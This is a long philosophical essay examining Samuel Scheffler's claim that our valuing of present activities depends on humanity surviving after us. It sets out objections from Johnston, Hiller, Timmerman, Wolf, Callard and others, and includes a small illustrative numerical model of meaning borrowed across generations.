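In 1961 the German-American political thinker Hans Morgenthau published an essay called "Death in the Nuclear Age". Many Americans were then relaxed about nuclear war. A report for the Eisenhower administration had suggested that it could give them a chance to show heroism, and *Life* and *Time* ran stories in which survivors left their bunkers after a few days and started to rebuild. Morgenthau feared that this optimism would make war more likely. He argued that as religious belief declines, everyone from peasants to founders of empires replaces the hope of personal immortality with the hope of leaving something behind. People who create something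 belong to an "unbroken chain" from the past into the future, and so can feel immortal in their works. Nuclear war would break the chain by destroying both the works and the civilisation they belonged to. It would even make heroism pointless, because no historians would be left to record it.

Morgenthau holds that we need future people because they keep a part of us alive. This is close to the wish to leave a trace, a wish Trisel distrusts. If Morgenthau's explanation were complete, our concern for posterity would be an indirect concern for ourselves.

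Simone de Beauvoir, the French existentialist, gave a less self-centred explanation. Writing under the Nazi occupation, she asked why anyone should bother to act when every project comes to an end. A project seems important while we are busy with it, but once we finish it we have to go beyond it and start another. She thought that serving God could not solve the problem, because people have to decide for themselves what God wants, and that serving humanity could not either, because people's goals conflict and we always work for some people against others. Her answer was that whatever we achieve is a "point of departure" for other people. An engineer builds a bridge so that others can use it, and a rabbi teaches the Talmud in the hope that his students will go on studying it. If free people can always carry a project further, the person who began it never wholly leaves it behind.

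Nagel's doubts about larger purposes suggest an objection to this view. If my taking up a project doesn't make it meaningful, it is hard to see how someone else's taking it up could. Altshuler replies that, for Beauvoir, a project gets its meaning from the fact that others could take it up, though they are free to ignore it. This makes her view more plausible, but it also makes it less clear how long she needs humanity to last. While the last generation is alive, its members can cross one another's bridges and answer one another's books. An early end to humanity would remove only the possibility that someone will always be able to go further, which would disappear one day anyway.

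Altshuler thinks Scheffler would rightly reject the idea that we care about future generations only because we want to be immortal. He thinks the two concerns are intertwined, and that we may want to outlive ourselves partly because we care about the people we would be living among.

### Whether strangers matter more to us than we do

Everyone now alive will be dead before very long, and we all know it, but world leaders hold no crisis meetings about it and most people get on with their work. Scheffler's infertility scenario leaves those deaths unchanged and adds only that no new people will be born. He argues that if this addition turns an accepted fact into a catastrophe, then in some respects we care more about whether future strangers will exist than about whether we and the people we love stay alive. In a short popular version of the argument on an NYU Law blog, he adds that even a tycoon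 who lives for his own glory might find his ambitions pointless if humanity were about to disappear.

Scheffler's claim is mainly that our ability to go on valuing things depends more on humanity's survival than on our own. He sees this dependence more as a way in which we are vulnerable to what happens to others than as a sign of hidden altruism. He knows that many people are terrified of death, and he does not claim that they would generally make greater sacrifices for posterity than for themselves.

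Perhaps the comparison only reflects what people are used to. We grow up knowing that we will die, while the people in James's novel grew up assuming that humanity would continue. Scheffler grants that the shock would make things worse, but he thinks that people who had always known they were the last generation would probably still lack confidence in their activities. He offers little support for this beyond finding the alternative implausible. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, gives some reason to doubt it. Hiller says that people do not panic about mortality because they have known about it since they were young and there is usually no single occasion for panic. Yet almost every death causes grief, Hiller adds, and many young people are shaken when they first understand that they will die. If people can learn to live with that knowledge, a last generation might also adjust to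 its situation.

Scheffler also tries to test the comparison with a choice. You can die sooner and have humanity survive long after you, or live longer but have everyone else die at once and spend your remaining years alone. He would choose without hesitation to die sooner. But he admits he would also rather die along with everyone else than be the only person left, so his choice may mostly show how much he dreads a world without other people.

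Kolodny suggested a better version. If you choose the longer life, you will live to old age among other people, and humanity will perish when you die. Anyone who would still give up some years for the sake of humanity can't be doing it to avoid being alone. Scheffler mentions this version in a note but does not say what he would choose. Even here, a mother might give up the years to save her own children. To isolate concern for strangers, one would have to ask whether she would die sooner so that people would still be born after everyone she knows had died peacefully of old age. Most people's answer to that question is far less obvious.

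Kolodny's chapter in the 2013 book raises a further difficulty about using our own deaths as the standard of comparison. According to the reading notes *Kolodny, Niko* (2014), Scheffler holds that we fear death both because it extinguishes us and because it deprives us of future goods. He also holds that people who never died could not lead lives in which things mattered to them, so we fear something we would be worse off without. Kolodny argues that the fear of being extinguished, unlike the fear of losing future goods, can't be an egoistic reason. If he is right, our attitude to our own deaths is a poor measure of how much we care about ourselves, and we can't easily use it to show that we care about strangers more.

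Hiller mainly objects to the logic of the comparison. Imagine someone crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Having all the fruit is worth 110 to her, having only the oranges is worth 100, and having no fruit is worth 0 because she will die. If she loses the apples and then the oranges, the first loss makes her worse off by 10 and the second by 100. This doesn't show that the oranges were worth ten times as much as the apples, because having only the apples might also have been worth 100. The second loss may be larger only because of the order in which she lost the fruit.

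Hiller thinks Scheffler makes the same mistake about people. We have already lost the chance to live as long as humanity will, and we do not regard this as a catastrophe, since other people will follow us. The infertility scenario may be so terrible because it combines two losses, with the present generation dying and no one coming after it. To find out which loss is worse, we would have to imagine a world in which people now alive survive for as long as humanity would have lasted, but no one new is ever born. Hiller suspects that many of us would prefer that world to the actual one.

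This seems right, and one of Scheffler's own concessions supports it. He allows that people who believe in a personal afterlife might not lose heart at the end of humanity, and that a person may need to believe in one kind of afterlife or the other to go on valuing things, just as the traveller needs either apples or oranges. The more basic claim is easier to defend. We are going to die, so we are like the traveller who has already lost her apples. Our confidence in what we do may well depend on there being people after us, even if it would not depend on them if we could live for a million years.

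There is also some doubt about whether strangers as such matter. Altshuler observes that the future people in Scheffler's examples are all continuous with us, because they share some of our values or make use of what we leave them. The philosopher Mark Johnston has asked whether people would sacrifice their own "tribe" so that humanity could last a few generations longer. Altshuler thinks that a future humanity with no connection to our culture and no use for our projects would not contribute to the meaning of our lives. He does not think this supports nationalist fears of being replaced by immigrants, because cultures that merge gradually keep the continuity that matters.

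### Whether people would react as Scheffler predicts

Perhaps the way humanity ended would dismay people more than the fact that it did. Johansson (2015), in *The Importance of a Good Ending*, questions whether our reactions to the doomsday scenario show that we want humans to exist long after our deaths, and suggests that Scheffler has underestimated how much a good ending matters. Someone could be appalled by an asteroid killing everyone without warning and still accept that human history has to end at some point.

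We can separate the two concerns by imagining a better ending. Suppose the last people have cured the worst diseases and settled their quarrels, freely decide not to have children, and live long, contented lives. If most of our dismay disappears when we imagine this ending, then our reaction to the asteroid mainly reflected our dislike of bad endings. The infertility scenario is only a partial test, because the last people in it die naturally but don't choose to be the last, and James surrounds them with boredom and decay.

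Johansson's suggestion threatens the argument from dismay more than the argument from loss of conviction. Even if humanity ended well, a treatment that would not be ready for two hundred years would help no one. But if a good ending would leave people happy to go on painting and cooking until the last day, the lack of future generations can't be the only cause of the apathy in James's novel.

The novel is a poor guide for other reasons. Hiller notes that society in the book breaks down partly because people hoard goods for their old age, knowing that no younger generation will look after them. In Alfonso Cuarón's 2006 film of the story, a baby is finally born and the factions go on fighting. Scheffler says that predictions about such extreme circumstances may be unreliable and can't be verified. He also mentions Dan Moller, who draws on research showing that people are surprisingly resilient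 after the death of a spouse or partner. Scheffler sets this aside because he is interested in losses that people foresee, not ones that have already happened. But the research should make us cautious about predicting lasting despair, because if people can recover their interest in life after losing the person they love most, they might also recover it some years after the last birth.

Hiller thinks philosophers should look to social science to find out how much people value future generations. Economists have generally found that people value benefits to future generations much less than benefits to themselves, and Hiller sees the same neglect in how slowly people have acted on climate change. Psychologists, however, have studied a concern for later generations that tends to grow as people age and comes partly from a wish to leave a legacy. Erik Erikson called it "generativity" in 1950,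 and Dan McAdams has found evidence for it.

Neither the economic studies nor the work on generativity tests the afterlife conjecture, and Scheffler cites no survey or experiment that does. The economic studies measure what people will give up for future generations, whereas the conjecture is about what people would stop caring about if there were none. People may give up little for something they would be devastated to lose, as many do with their health. The work on generativity shows that some people care about future generations, but not that their interest in physics or good food depends on there being any.

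A direct test would be hard to arrange. Researchers could ask people how they would feel in an infertile world, but the answers would be guesses, like Scheffler's own. They could also study people who sincerely believe that humanity will end soon and see whether they have lost interest in their work. Most of those people, however, probably expect to die in the catastrophe along with everyone they love, and Scheffler introduced the infertility scenario to remove that complication.

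## Which projects would lose their value if no one came after us

According to Scheffler's afterlife conjecture, people would stop seeing many of their activities as worthwhile if they knew that humanity was about to end. They might be wrong to do so. Timmerman argues that people would have reason to despair less than Scheffler expects them to. Whether he is right depends on how much the value of each project depends on the future. A cure for cancer needs patients and a play needs an audience, but dinner with a friend may be worthwhile whatever happens afterwards.

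### Goals and beneficiaries

A project can depend on the future because its goal can only be reached later, or because the people it would help do not exist yet. Cancer research depends on the future in both ways, but some projects depend on it in only one. Suppose humanity has eighty years left. An astronomer who needs two hundred years of observations to track the slow drift of a star cannot succeed, even if her result was never going to help anybody. An engineer who has just found a better way to protect buildings from earthquakes has already succeeded, but most of the people her method would have protected will never live. Her work keeps part of its value because it will still save some people who are alive now.

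Timmerman explains losses like the engineer's by the principle that how meaningful a project is depends at least partly on how much it benefits beings who matter morally. This allows for other sources of meaning, such as the difficulty of the work. Cancer research might be worth something even in a world without a future, because it takes so much ingenuity. But its main point is to relieve suffering and save lives, so researchers in that world would be right to think it much less worthwhile.

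Timmerman calls a project future-oriented if it mainly aims to benefit people who do not exist yet, and present-oriented if it aims to benefit people who already exist. A pension scheme for today's twenty-year-olds is present-oriented, although it will not pay out for decades.

Some projects would keep their value if no one came after us, as long as the world itself survived. Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, gives the example of saving the African rhino from being wiped out by humans. This would be pointless if an asteroid were about to destroy the earth, but it might become more urgent if humans were infertile, because the rhinos would be safe once we had gone.

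Other goals belong to humanity as a whole. Jonathan Knutzen argued in 2023 that extinction would be bad partly because it would leave shared projects such as science unfinished. Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, replies that science might one day be complete, but other shared projects, such as making art and ensuring that people have decent lives, can never be finished. Masny also argues that if billions of people completed science in fifty years, this would plausibly be as meaningful as the same work spread over five thousand. If so, science needs a future only long enough for people to do the work of completing it.

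Masny and Knutzen both ask what extinction would prevent. If humanity dies out before completing science, it loses whatever meaning the completed project would have had. But the theorems people have already proved may still have been worth proving.

### Plays, proofs and their audiences

Timmerman imagines a brilliant playwright who is working on a masterpiece when she learns that soon after her death nobody will be left to read, perform or watch a play. If Scheffler is right, she will think finishing her play is much less valuable than she had supposed, and she may give up.

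Harry Frankfurt, one of four philosophers who replied to Scheffler in *Death and the Afterlife*, thought that an artist could have good reason to carry on. In a passage that Altshuler quotes, he says that producing a marvellous painting, string quartet or novel may be "enormously satisfying to the artist" even if no one will be around after doomsday to admire it. He thought the same about anything that has final value, meaning that we value it for its own sake. Oxford University Press's study questions on his reply, *How the Afterlife Matters*, give music, friendship and creative activity as his examples. Frankfurt thought that Scheffler had underestimated how much of what we do has final value.

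Altshuler objects that valuing a thing is different from valuing the work of producing it. A philosopher can think philosophy is valuable for its own sake and still see no point in writing more of it. Altshuler imagines Frankfurt stranded on an island with a quill and a scroll, knowing that the sea will swallow the island shortly after his death, before anyone can find the scroll. Altshuler suspects that most of us in Frankfurt's position would not write the reply to Scheffler, even if we found the topic interesting and could not think it through properly without writing.

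This is mainly a point about motivation, and someone who cannot face writing may still have good reason to write. Altshuler's second point is about value. He thinks that people's satisfaction usually comes from producing work for an audience, and that an achievement is "in an important sense, incomplete without an audience". He argues that other people's appreciation is part of what makes the work worthy of honour, as well as a pleasant result of it.

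Even if that is true, the playwright has an audience, because the end of humanity takes away only the people who would have come later, not the contemporaries Frankfurt loses on the island. Altshuler anticipates this reply. He suggests that approval has to be ongoing, since otherwise we could not tell good work from work that follows a fad, and that a creative work may get some of its value from contributing to a continuing conversation.

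The first suggestion seems to confuse a work's quality with our evidence of it. If a play would have been performed for three centuries, it is already good on its first night, though the critics may not know it. The second is more plausible, because some works are written to provoke an answer. A philosopher who raises a problem hoping that others will solve it has lost something if nobody will have time to try. But a conversation can be worth having even if it ends, and the speakers have the rest of their lives to continue it.

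The mathematician who learns that humanity has less than a century left is better off than the playwright, because competent readers have already checked her proof. She loses later readers, but her proof has already had the audience that Altshuler thinks an achievement needs.

### Belonging to a tradition

Scheffler distinguishes two ways a project can depend on a tradition. Some projects are meant to enrich or sustain it, like training the next generation of church organists. Others make sense only within it, like playing a particular hymn at a wedding. He thinks many projects of both kinds would come to seem less important if the tradition were about to end.

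Timmerman states this idea as a principle about conservative projects: how meaningful a project is depends at least partly on how much it helps preserve what people value. This could explain why even a present-oriented project, such as the playwright's, would lose some of its meaning. Timmerman doubts that such a reaction would be appropriate and gives an example.

Timmerman imagines Alice, who is carving a grand ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the guests will not discuss it with anyone else. She has never expected it to influence other artists. While carving, she learns that humanity is infertile. The same guests will enjoy the sculpture exactly as they would have otherwise, but no one will carry on the tradition of sculpting after the last people die. Timmerman thinks it would be a mistake for Alice to conclude that her sculpture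 is now less valuable. He accepts that reasonable people can disagree with this intuition, so he does not rely on it later.

The example works well because it leaves Alice's goal and audience unchanged, and it is hard to say what the sculpture has lost. But it does not refute the principle, because the sculpture was never going to preserve anything, so the principle does not imply that it has lost much. Suppose instead that Alice had accepted the commission in order to train three apprentices, who would later teach their own. The guests would enjoy the same sculpture, but part of her goal would now fail. So a work can belong to a tradition without needing the tradition to continue, though some works do need it.

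### Preserving valuable things or preserving valuing

Seana Shiffrin, another of the four respondents, broadly accepted the afterlife conjecture but questioned Scheffler's explanation of it. Scheffler had said that valuing a thing is closely connected with wanting it preserved. According to the reading notes *Shiffrin, Seana Valentine* (2014), she replied that some valuable things need to end, including our own lives, and that values change. It can be hard to see new values displace old ones, but she thought doomsday would be so dispiriting more because it would end the whole practice of valuing things and acting on reasons. She also suggested that valuable things would disappear "for no reason or for bad reasons".

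Suppose that people stop writing sonnets because they have come to prefer another kind of poem. A poet who loves sonnets may be sad, but her successors will have considered what she cared about and made a choice. If an asteroid killed everyone, no one would be left to make that choice. On Shiffrin's account, the poet can therefore accept the end of the sonnet more easily than the end of humanity.

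One of Shiffrin's two explanations can apply without the other. If the last people freely decided, for good reasons, to have no children, the practice of valuing would end, but valuable things would not disappear for no reason. Both explain why we want there to be people who value things after us, but neither gives us a reason to think that tonight's concert will be worth less without them.

Shiffrin also compared losing our future with losing our past. Suppose we found out that aliens had created us very recently and planted false evidence of a long human history. She thought this discovery would be unsettling, but not nearly as bad as finding out that we had no future. For some traditional projects, the opposite seems true. A monk who sings a chant because people have sung it for a thousand years might be more shaken to learn that nobody ever had than to learn that the singing would stop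 after his death.

### Activities that are complete in the doing

Scheffler has speculated that if no one came after us, even things that do not seem to need a future, such as a good meal, an evening with a friend or a musical performance, might stop being rewarding. He adds that we could not then be confident that anything would count as a good life.

A critic can use the infertility scenario to argue against this suggestion. The people in it live out their normal lives in one another's company, and can go on making music and helping their friends. The particular things they value may change, but they can still value things for good reasons. The last survivor would be terribly lonely, but that shows only that people need company, which contemporaries can provide. A scientist who knows that nobody will live to see a hard problem solved may still reasonably think that working on it is a good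 use of her mind. Scheffler cannot simply drop the scenario, because his reading of our horror at doomsday depends on it.

This objection seems right about meals and friendships. Scheffler clearly explains what cancer research would lose, but only tentatively suggests what dinner would lose. The objection is much weaker for projects meant to help people who would never exist.

### Switching to other projects

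Timmerman's main argument is about whole lives. He grants that some projects would lose much of their value, but thinks that people could take up others. He also considers, without endorsing it, the principle that engaging in meaningful projects makes a person better off, other things being equal. If this principle is true, someone whose work lost its meaning would be worse off unless something else made up for the loss.

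Suppose a young cancer researcher reasonably expects her life to have a certain total value. She then learns that humanity is infertile, so her research will contribute less than she had thought. New projects would compensate her if they gave her life at least as much total value as she had expected. Timmerman holds that the end of humanity is necessarily bad for her overall only if it prevents her from engaging in any projects that could compensate her. He argues that most people would have plenty of such projects, provided that they had many years left, society did not collapse, and the population was still as large as it is now when they heard the news.

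One reason is that most people have less to replace than the researcher does. The most common jobs at every income level seem to serve people who already exist. The news would also create useful new work, such as counselling people in despair or helping them change careers. Timmerman cites Susan Wolf's suggestion that people might find a new solidarity in facing the end together. They would also no longer have to make sacrifices for future generations, so they could burn fuel and build golf courses as they liked. He thinks this would make them more comfortable, though it would not necessarily give their lives more meaning.

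Timmerman puts most weight on valuable projects that are already available. His main example is fighting global poverty. He cites figures that put more than a billion people in extreme poverty and over 80% of the world's population below ten dollars a day. If one cancer researcher leaves her job, someone equally good will probably fill it. But too few people are willing to put their time and money into fighting poverty, and someone who did so could save the lives of hundreds of children. A researcher who made this change might do more good than she had ever expected.

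### Whether substitutes are enough

A defender of Scheffler can accept all of this and still hold the survival claim, which is about the meaning of activities. The researcher needs compensation only because her research has lost some of its value. Timmerman's argument limits how much this loss has to matter to her life, but it does not show that her research is as worthwhile as before.

The defender can also ask whether the researcher will care about her new work. On Wolf's account, meaning requires a person to be attracted to a project that is worth caring about. Someone who has loved cell biology since childhood may send half her salary to a malaria charity and feel nothing. She would be doing a great deal of good, but on Wolf's account the project would add little meaning to her life. Timmerman says he is describing how people ought to react, not how they would. But if meaning depends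 partly on what a person cares about, this distinction does not fully answer the objection. The researcher may have excellent reason to take up the new project and still get less meaning from it than from the old one.

Some losses may also be hard to replace with something of equal value. Hiller observes, in a discussion of present and future people, that things with instrumental value can typically be replaced in a way that things with intrinsic value cannot. This may apply to projects too. If the researcher valued her laboratory only as a means of saving lives, she should be satisfied with a better means. If she also valued her part in a long attempt to understand the disease, saving lives elsewhere would not replace that. Her life could still be just as good overall, as a widower's can be when he remarries happily, even though she had lost something she valued.

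Timmerman's argument is most persuasive about people who hear the news early and have been doing less good than they could. A doctor who already spends her life treating the poorest children has no obviously better project to switch to, and eventually there will be no children left for her to treat. Timmerman acknowledges that there would be fewer compensating projects as the population shrank.

Scheffler's more speculative suggestion is that even ordinary goods depend on a continuing human history. If that were true, all the substitutes would fail. But it is hard to believe this of saving a child's life, because the child would have decades ahead of her, and she and her parents would have good reason to be glad of them. As long as helping people who already exist keeps its value, many people can find worthwhile things to do, even if they never find anything they love as much as their old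 work.

### Sorrow without a victim

If everyone could find good enough substitutes, the infertility scenario might be bad for nobody overall. Timmerman thinks people could still be right to lament it. He compares them to a family who plan a visit to the Louvre for years and take art history classes to prepare. The museum burns down the night before their visit, so they spend the time cycling and seeing other sights, and have a better holiday than they would have had otherwise. The fire is good for them overall, but they are right to be sorry about the paintings they will never see.

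People in the infertility scenario would have an impartial reason for sorrow because the world will contain far less good than they had justifiably expected. To show that this can be a reason even when no existing person is worse off, Timmerman imagines that we have strong evidence that intelligent life is about to appear on a distant planet and flourish there for hundreds of millions of years. We then learn that a black hole will destroy the planet first. It would be callous to feel nothing about this.

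Many people would also have a more personal reason to grieve, because they had planned their lives around having children and may have turned down jobs or saved money to do so. Timmerman borrows an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan to explain why they could be right to grieve even if they ended up no worse off. In it, you are twenty and have a disease that will kill you within five years. A treatment would give you about sixty more happy years, but it would erase your memories and radically change your character and values. You might be better off taking it and still have good reason to be sad about losing what matters to you now. Similarly, a person who had built her life around becoming a mother could grieve for that life while making a good one without children.

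These two reasons could explain much of our dismay at the infertility scenario without implying that anything we do now has lost its point. But both depend on what people had expected. A generation that had always known it would be the last would have neither reason, yet Scheffler thinks its members would still lack confidence in what they did. If he is right, something other than disappointed expectations must explain that lack of confidence.

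The table below sets out what each kind of project would lose if no one came after us, and what it could keep.

| Kind of project | Example | What it loses | What it can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its goal lies in the distant future | A cure for cancer that is two centuries away | Its goal | Anything useful or interesting found along the way |
| It mainly benefits people who do not exist yet | A new way to protect buildings from earthquakes | Most of the people it was for | Its benefits to people now alive |
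| It is for readers or spectators | A play, or a mathematical proof | Its later audience | Its present audience and its quality |
| It aims to sustain a tradition | Training apprentices who will train others | Its tradition, and so its goal | What the apprentices themselves gain |
| It belongs to a tradition but does not aim to sustain it | An ice sculpture for one night | Probably nothing | Its goal and its whole audience |
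| It is complete in the doing | A meal, an evening with a friend, a performance | Nothing, unless a good life needs a place in a continuing history | Its final value |

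## The last generation and the question of how long is long enough

Everyone who knows some astronomy knows that humanity will end, but few people lose heart over it. Yet an end within a generation or so seems to make much of life pointless. Scheffler discusses this difference through a scene in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* (1977). Alvy Singer, aged nine, has stopped doing his homework because he has read that the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. His mother, who has taken him to a doctor, objects that they live in Brooklyn, and Brooklyn is not expanding. The doctor assures him that nothing will happen for billions of years.

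The scene is funny because the end is so remote. But Scheffler thinks that if the universe were going to end soon after Alvy's natural life, the boy "might have a point". In a radio interview, Central Florida Public Media's *A Philosopher's Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler put the end only ten or twenty years away. That case is less useful because Alvy would die young, which would give him other reasons to skip his homework. A more revealing case is one in which Alvy lives to eighty and humanity ends shortly afterwards.

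### Why a distant end troubles so few people

Scheffler takes it as given that a distant end does not generally affect us as a near one would. To stay calm, he says, we do not need humanity to be immortal, only to survive for "a healthy and indefinitely long period" after our deaths. He is not sure that we have a reason to be satisfied with this. He guesses that we don't know how to think about billions of years. We judge what matters on a much smaller scale, and we get confused when we try to combine the two scales. He also suspects that Alvy is funny partly because we have a nagging sense that the end of the universe ought to bother us too.

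This might explain our calm, but it does not justify it. If we are calm only because we can't take in the facts, someone who could take them in might rightly despair. The psychological explanation is also doubtful, since cosmologists work with billions of years every day and do not seem unusually prone to Alvy's trouble.

Scientific American's *Our Actions Don't Matter in a Cosmic Sense* offers a simpler diagnosis. It defines "Alvy's Error" as judging the purpose of something at the wrong level of analysis. Alvy's mother makes much the same point about Brooklyn. This helps explain why a distant end should not matter to a schoolboy, and it allows that a near one might, since mass infertility would certainly affect life in Brooklyn. But it doesn't establish how near the end has to be. The economist Tyler Cowen once guessed in a public talk that humanity had about 700 years left. Most people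 would probably find that less comfortable than a billion years and less alarming than thirty, and neither diagnosis helps them decide whether it is enough.

In her reply to Scheffler, Susan Wolf objected that if Alvy is mistaken to give up his homework, then perhaps we would be mistaken to give up our own work in the doomsday scenario. According to the reading notes *Comments to Death and the Afterlife* (2014), she found the difference between our two reactions troubling for Scheffler because she thinks of people as rational. A rational person who reacts differently to two cases should be able to point to a relevant difference between them, and here the only obvious difference is when the end comes.

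In principle, the argument works in either direction, so someone certain that despair is the right response to doomsday could conclude that Alvy was right. But we have better evidence about Alvy's situation, because we are in it. People have known for generations that the sun will die and have still found their work worthwhile, whereas nobody has lived in an infertile world.

For some projects, however, it matters when humanity ends. A cancer researcher whose cure is two centuries away will fail if humanity ends in fifty years but may succeed if it ends in a billion. Wolf's reply does not show that the researcher would be wrong to lose heart. It is stronger against Scheffler's tentative suggestion that even the value of a good meal or an evening with a friend depends on human history continuing. If the evening is worthwhile even though humanity will end in a billion years, it is hard to see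 why it would not be worthwhile if humanity were to end in a hundred.

### Johnston's Ponzi objection

Scheffler makes three claims about what depends on people living after us. The attitude claim is that many things would matter less to us if we lost confidence that others would live on. The value claim is that things really are valuable only if others will live on. The justification claim is that we have good reason to care about things only if others will live on. The afterlife conjecture directly supports only the attitude claim, but Scheffler thinks we tacitly accept the other two as well.

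To show this, he imagines that we have lost heart because humanity is about to end, and that an all-powerful being offers to help. It could give humanity back its future, or give us a drug that made us falsely believe in one. Either would restore our enthusiasm, but we would not think them equally good. We might say that if we took the drug, our activities would only seem to matter. So we seem to think that whether they matter depends on humanity having a future, and not just on our believing that it has one.

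Scheffler grants that we might be wrong about this. He finds it implausible that we are wrong about cancer research, but he is less certain about scholarship. If a historian in an infertile world lost faith in his planned research on Bulgarian military history, he might be making a mistake, or he might have discovered that its value had always depended on an "ongoing human history". Elsewhere Scheffler makes a stronger claim, that we need humanity to have a future if the very idea that things matter is to "retain a secure place in our conceptual repertoire".

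Mark Johnston replied to this bolder claim in *Is Life a Ponzi Scheme?*, his review of Scheffler's book for Boston Review. A Ponzi scheme is a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. It collapses when no new investors join, because it never earned anything. Johnston fears that on Scheffler's view, each generation similarly takes the value of its life from the next.

Johnston first argues that human survival alone would not be enough. He imagines futures in which families of gangsters fight each other across the galaxy, hungry aliens keep us as docile food, or everyone spends their whole life on reality television. He says that such a future would demoralise him at least as much as no future at all. If our dismay at extinction shows that we need a future, our dismay at these prospects should show that we need one in which at least some people live "value-laden" lives,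 Scheffler's term for lives full of activities and relationships that people value.

No one with a value-laden life comes after the last human beings, so by this standard their own lives are not value-laden. But then no one with a value-laden life comes after their parents either, and the same reasoning applies to their grandparents and everyone before them. So if humanity ever ends, this standard implies that no one has ever lived a value-laden life and that Alvy was right to think his homework was pointless.

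Johnston noticed the same structure when a devoted mother said at a dinner party that nobody can flourish unless they have children who flourish. The last people will have no children, so by her standard they will not flourish, and neither will their parents or anyone else in history. Johnston calls any requirement like this a Ponzi condition. People can meet it only if humanity goes on forever.

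He rejects the condition instead of concluding that nothing has ever mattered. He thinks we can see that it is false by looking at our own lives. Eating, dancing, making love, raising children and telling stories give people a joy that does not depend on anyone validating it later. Helping people who are in distress now and finding a reasonable way to live together are also worthwhile. He thinks Alvy's real problem is a lack of joy.

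A defender of Scheffler can reject the argument's first step. Handfield, in *A good exit*, a paper on how our species should end, thinks Scheffler need not require an infinite line of descendants. Following the philosopher Antti Kauppinen, Handfield assumes only that people must pursue our projects for a substantial but finite period after our deaths. Whether this reply works depends on what the future has to contain.

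Suppose that a generation's work has value only if ten more generations follow it. The last ten generations fail this condition, but every earlier generation meets it. Now suppose that the ten later generations must themselves live value-laden lives. The last ten fail as before, but now the generation before them fails too, because its successors' lives are not value-laden, and so does every earlier generation for the same reason. So limiting the period to ten generations, or to any other number, does not block Johnston's argument if our successors have to meet the same condition as we do. Handfield's version avoids the argument if it requires only that later people pursue our projects, but Johnston could still ask why it would help us for people to carry on our work if they had no good reason to do it.

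The better defence is that Scheffler claims only that many activities depend on the future, and he makes exceptions for friendship and relief from severe pain. A life that has some value of its own and borrows some from the future is not a Ponzi scheme, just as a company with both earnings and loans is not a fraud.

### A small numerical model

A simple model shows how much difference this makes. It is only an illustration, since nobody can measure meaning on a scale, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that each generation's meaning has two parts. One part, *a*, comes from its own activities whatever happens later. The other is a fraction, *b*, of the meaning that the next generation has:

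meaning of a generation = *a* + *b* × meaning of the next generation

Let *a* be 40 and *b* be 0.6. The last generation has no successors, so its meaning is 40. The generation before it has a meaning of 40 + 0.6 × 40 = 64, and the one before that has 40 + 0.6 × 64 = 78.4. The figures for earlier generations rise towards 100 but never reach it. A generation followed by *k* others has a meaning of 100 × (1 − 0.6^(*k*+1)).

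Someone who shares Scheffler's view that very little would remain at the end could choose a smaller *a* and a larger *b*, say 5 and 0.95. The ceiling is still 100, but the last generation has only 5. The table compares these two cases with one in which *a* is 0 and all meaning is borrowed.

| Generations still to come | *a* = 40, *b* = 0.6 | *a* = 5, *b* = 0.95 | *a* = 0, any *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
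| 0 | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 64 | 9.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 78.4 | 14.3 | 0 |
| 9 | 99.4 | 40.1 | 0 |
| 28 | almost 100 | 77.4 | 0 |
| 89 | almost 100 | 99.0 | 0 |

Johnston's collapse happens only in the last column, where *a* is 0 and each generation's meaning depends entirely on the future. In a finite chain, the last generation then has no meaning to pass back, so no earlier generation has any either. Even an endless chain does not clearly help. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, every generation has the same amount of meaning, but that amount could be 100, 50 or none. If *b* is less than 1, each generation needs more meaning than the one before it, so unless meaning can grow without limit, they must all have none. As long as *a* is above zero, however small, every generation has some meaning of its own and the chain does not collapse.

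The model also suggests an answer to the puzzle about Alvy. In both columns where *a* is above zero, meaning falls steeply near the end and barely changes far from it. If we are like the people in those columns, it makes sense to be calm about an end in a billion years and dismayed by one that comes just after us. We would not need to explain our calm as a failure to imagine billions of years.

How long humanity needs to last then depends on how much of our meaning we borrow. If a generation lasts 25 years, Cowen's 700 years amount to 28 more generations. With *b* at 0.6, that would give us almost all the meaning we would have if humanity lasted forever. With *b* at 0.95, we would lose more than a fifth of it, and it would take 89 more generations, or over 2,200 years, to come within one per cent of the maximum.

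This assumes that the two parts are added together. If nothing could have meaning without a future, nothing the last generation did would have any. We therefore can't use the model to prove that *a* is above zero. The evidence for that has to come from examples such as Johnston's joys, or the child whose pain is worth relieving two weeks before the end.

### What the last people could live for

The philosopher Agnes Callard worries about the same collapse in an essay she wrote for the magazine *The Point* early in the Covid-19 pandemic. She thinks Scheffler is right that many projects depend on future generations, and admits she panics when she imagines her sons' generation as the last. But she says of Scheffler that "he had better be wrong", because she knows there will not always be future generations.

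Johnston's collapse is a matter of logic, whereas Callard's works through people's expectations. She compares it to a food shortage that begins because people expect others to stockpile. If we expect the last people to be depressed and apathetic, they can't give meaning to the generation before them, which then can't give meaning to the one before it, and so on until the despair reaches us. This makes the last generation the "linchpin of the whole system". If its members could live well knowing that no one would follow them, the collapse would never begin.

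Callard thinks the last generation will need to be braver than we are. Her model of courage is the passengers on United Airlines Flight 93, who fought their hijackers on 11 September 2001, so that the plane crashed in a field instead of the Capitol. She finds their courage astonishing because things still mattered enormously to them in the face of certain death. But the passengers could tell themselves that they were saving other people, and the last generation will have no later people to save. Callard asks what its members could care about passionately, and says that she does not know the answer "nor even whether there is one".

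She supports her worry by observing that nobody would take up the violin a few hours before dying, but that is mainly because the violin takes years to learn. In the infertility scenario, the last people have whole lifetimes, and someone who took it up at twenty could play for sixty years. Her example shows that some activities need time, but not that they need later generations.

*Comments to Death and the Afterlife* reports that Wolf believes the last people would not be happy but could still lead meaningful lives, because caring for and comforting others would still be meaningful. She also thinks that artists and scholars might well continue their work, since many of them hope only to make a small contribution for people of their own time. The notes also report Frankfurt's view that what matters to us is that other people, now or later, are in some way aware of us. If he is right, our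 contemporaries can provide much of what Scheffler thinks we need future generations for.

This answer becomes weaker as the population shrinks. Trisel estimates that if people stopped having children today, humanity would take 110 to 120 years to die out. For most of that time there would be plenty of people to look after, and each year more of them would be old and frail. But the last person alive would have nobody to comfort.

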